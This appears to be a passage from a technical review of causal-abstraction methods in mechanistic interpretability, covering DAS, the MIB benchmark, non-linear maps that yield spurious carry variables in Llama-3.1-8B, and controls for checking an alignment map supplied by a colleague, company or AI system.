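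Success on altered prompts is harder to achieve with an empty map than a high IIA is, because a lookup map has no entries for those prompts. But the result supports the location more than the algorithm, because a subspace that held only the final answer might also do well on the test. For some of the more open-ended tasks, researchers have identified only part of the mechanism. DAS also restricts the maps to rotations. To learn whether the test remains informative for non-linear maps, someone would have to repeat it with a RevNet, preferably one fitted to an algorithm that the model is known not to use.

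### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. In one of its two tracks, which is about locating causal variables, participants submit an invertible map, its inverse, and the coordinates that hold the variable, and the score is IIA. The benchmark fixes the pairs of inputs and uses only models that get at least 75% on the task. It has training, validation and public test sets, plus a private test set.

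Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition built on MIB. Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal-variable track. They added non-linear steps to DAS: in one version a tanh function, which squashes each value to between −1 and 1, and in the other a small neural network as well. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

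| Variable | Whole hidden state swapped | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | |
| Position of the correct option | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | | 81 (94) |
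| Answer token | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | | 95 (100) |

The gains on cities are large, but the small network adds nothing there beyond the tanh. Carrying didn't improve. In the last row, swapping the whole hidden state scores 100% at the best layer, so a method can get a perfect score there without isolating anything.

It is also unclear how non-linear the winning maps were. Arad and colleagues say the small network operates only during training. If the map in the final test is an ordinary rotation, the gain means plain DAS had missed better rotations, and is not evidence that Llama encodes cities non-linearly. They nevertheless credit non-linear features in their conclusions.

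The held-out tests only partly answer the triviality objection. They rule out a pure lookup table but not a map that has learned to compute the variable, which is why Arad and colleagues call for more controls. Their results include no scores for untrained models.

The private test for indirect object identification uses names and objects that are missing from the public data, but nobody submitted a causal-variable entry for that task. For the addition task, there are only 10,000 ways to choose two numbers below 100, so the 34,400 training examples must repeat many of the same pairs. A held-out addition example may therefore use a pair that also appears in training.

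### A nearly linear map that finds the wrong carry

The carry variable also appears in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the dilemma. The paper extends DAS slightly by applying an invertible linear function to just two of the coordinates after the rotation. Rotations can't align the carry well in Llama-3.1-8B, but the extended map succeeded on held-out problems.

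They argue that it succeeded by joining two unrelated directions. One separates problems with a carry from problems without, and the other pushes the model's answer up or down by ten. The two directions resemble the idle and dormant units described earlier, except that both can be active in ordinary runs.

A two-number hidden state $(d, s)$ shows why the small extension matters. Let $d$ be 1 with a carry and −1 without. Let $s$ be 0 on every ordinary input, and suppose the answer drops by ten if $s$ falls below −3. Swapping along one rotated direction can change $s$ by at most 1, which is too little. A general linear map can use the coordinates

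$$z_1 = d + \tfrac{s}{2}, \qquad z_2 = d$$

The base (1, 0) has coordinates (1, 1), and the source (−1, 0) has (−1, −1). Taking $z_1$ from the source gives (−1, 1), which converts back to $d = 1$ and $s = -4$. The answer drops by ten, as it should when the carry disappears, although $d$ had no effect on the answer before the swap. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two groups of hidden states are compact and far enough apart and no state lies too close to the steering threshold.

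To check the real map, they moved hidden states to many points in the two-coordinate plane and recorded how the answer changed. Ordinary states lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, with the carry varying along one diagonal and the shift of ten along the other. For comparison, they ran the same check on genuine subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b, where singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

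They also deleted the two coordinates. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. The drop is slightly larger than for random pairs but still tiny, so the model's accuracy barely depends on what the map found. Other parts of the model might compensate for the loss, and the model might represent the carry in some other, perhaps non-linear, way.

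The most informative controls used the same kind of map but changed the algorithm. The map could make the carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, and it could make the subject's gender decide whether Pythia's verb was singular or plural. A researcher who had tested "the carry adds seven" alongside "the carry adds ten" would have had reason to doubt the high score.

### Testing more than the final answer

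The only part of the algorithm that IIA uses is its output after a swap. Muratore and Mathis point out that researchers therefore write a complete algorithm but use very little of it. Their alternative, a semantic program, consists only of a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce.

Suppose a question offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A, in that order. The correct option is second in the base question and fourth in the source question. The base should take on the source's position, so the model should answer A, the fourth label. The training target is the model's own probability distribution over the four positions on the source question, so no one has to supply the correct answer.

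On MIB, this method performs about as well as DAS when both have the same data and training budget. It captures the model's mistakes better. Muratore and Mathis tested swaps from 111 science questions that Gemma-2-2B gets wrong. With this method, the base took on the model's wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on correct answers.

Matching a whole distribution is stricter than matching the most probable answer, but it still tests only the output, so an unrestricted map could probably pass this too. The network is continuous, so if one hidden state makes True nearly certain and another makes False nearly certain, any path between them passes through every probability in between. A lookup map could send each mixed point to a state with the required probability. Muratore and Mathis keep their maps linear for this reason, citing Sutter and colleagues, and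 acknowledge that even a linear subspace may act through an unrelated pathway.

Their own results show that an intervention can influence a model's answer without locating the variable behind it. They trained a controller to push the model towards a requested answer without a source prompt. For carrying in Gemma-2-2B, the controller succeeded 63.7% of the time, while ordinary swaps in the subspace succeeded 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. The controller therefore had some influence over the answer even though swaps there could not move the carry between prompts.

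Lorenz and Tull propose a requirement on the inside of the computation. Ordinary abstraction has to hold for queries, such as "what is the output if $B_1$ is True?" In their mechanism-level abstraction, each rule of the algorithm must also correspond to its own piece of the network. If $c$ is the rule for one variable and $\pi(c)$ is the matching piece, the condition is

$$c \circ \tau = \tau \circ \pi(c)$$

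where $\tau$ translates network values into algorithm values and $\circ$ means doing one step after another, right to left. For $B_1$, this demands a piece of the network that takes in only items 1 and 2 and produces the part assigned to $B_1$.

The lookup maps in the proof of Theorem 1 fail this condition, because the coordinate for $B_1$ identifies the whole input, including items 3 and 4. But an unrestricted map can be rearranged to pass. Suppose a layer keeps all inputs distinct, and let one coordinate encode items 1 and 2 and another encode items 3 and 4. Each coordinate depends on the right items, and every swap produces a natural hidden state, so hierarchical equality passes even if the layer hasn't compared any items. This is an inference from the definition, and Lorenz and Tull leave open how significant the notion is and how often it applies. The exact condition may also be too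 strict for a trained network, where most units receive some input from every item.

According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without that agreement determining where the detailed model represents each variable. Requirements on mechanisms, or on which block of the network holds each variable, may make a claim more specific, but researchers still have to limit the maps that define the blocks.

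### When someone else supplies the map

Suppose a colleague, a company or an AI system supplies an algorithm and a finished alignment map, with a reported IIA of 0.98. Recomputing the score takes little compute. Each test needs a run on the source and a patched run on the base, so 1,000 tests take about 2,000 runs and no training. The recipient can confirm that this map has this score on these swaps, but can't tell from the score how many other maps, layers and algorithms the supplier tried first.

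Some of the gain from that search is luck, which testing on new data can remove. MIB's private test set for multiple-choice questions has 50 examples. If a method's true score were 50% in each of 25 layers, with independent errors, the best layer would typically score about 64% on a set of that size. Chang and colleagues avoid this inflation by using separate pairs to fit the correspondence, to choose the sites and strengths, and to measure the final score.

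A recipient should also withhold some names, number ranges and prompt formats from the supplier from the start. If the recipient withholds only random pairs, a map that has memorised each input could still pass the test. The two sides also have to agree on the mix of swaps.

Testing on new data can't correct for a map class that is too flexible, since the RevNets also scored high on unseen inputs. So the supplier has to commit to the class before seeing any scores: whether the maps are rotations or something broader, how many coordinates each variable gets, how many parameters the maps have, and how long they are trained. Committing only to "linear" maps is too vague, because the extra two-coordinate step was enough to produce a false carry.

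The layer and token position also need to be fixed before the test. If the supplier can pick the layer afterwards, the test checks only whether some layer passes, not whether the network has compared the first two items by layer 1.

The recipient also needs baselines with the same map class and training budget. Useful ones are a patch that does nothing, a swap of the whole hidden state, a random subspace, an untrained copy of the network, and at least one rival algorithm. The last two require training new maps, so the supplier has to provide the training procedure as well as the map. This takes far more compute than recomputing IIA, though still not much for small models.

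Even published baselines need checking. Muratore and Mathis found that versions of the MIB paper report different addition scores, and they used the version they could reproduce from the released code.

Researchers doing exploratory work can't fix every choice in advance, because they often learn which layer or variable matters only by looking. They can still treat the map they find as a hypothesis, write down the choices that led to it, and repeat the whole procedure on another training run of the same network. If the map comes from an AI system that can try thousands of combinations overnight, it is better for the recipient to choose the second network herself.
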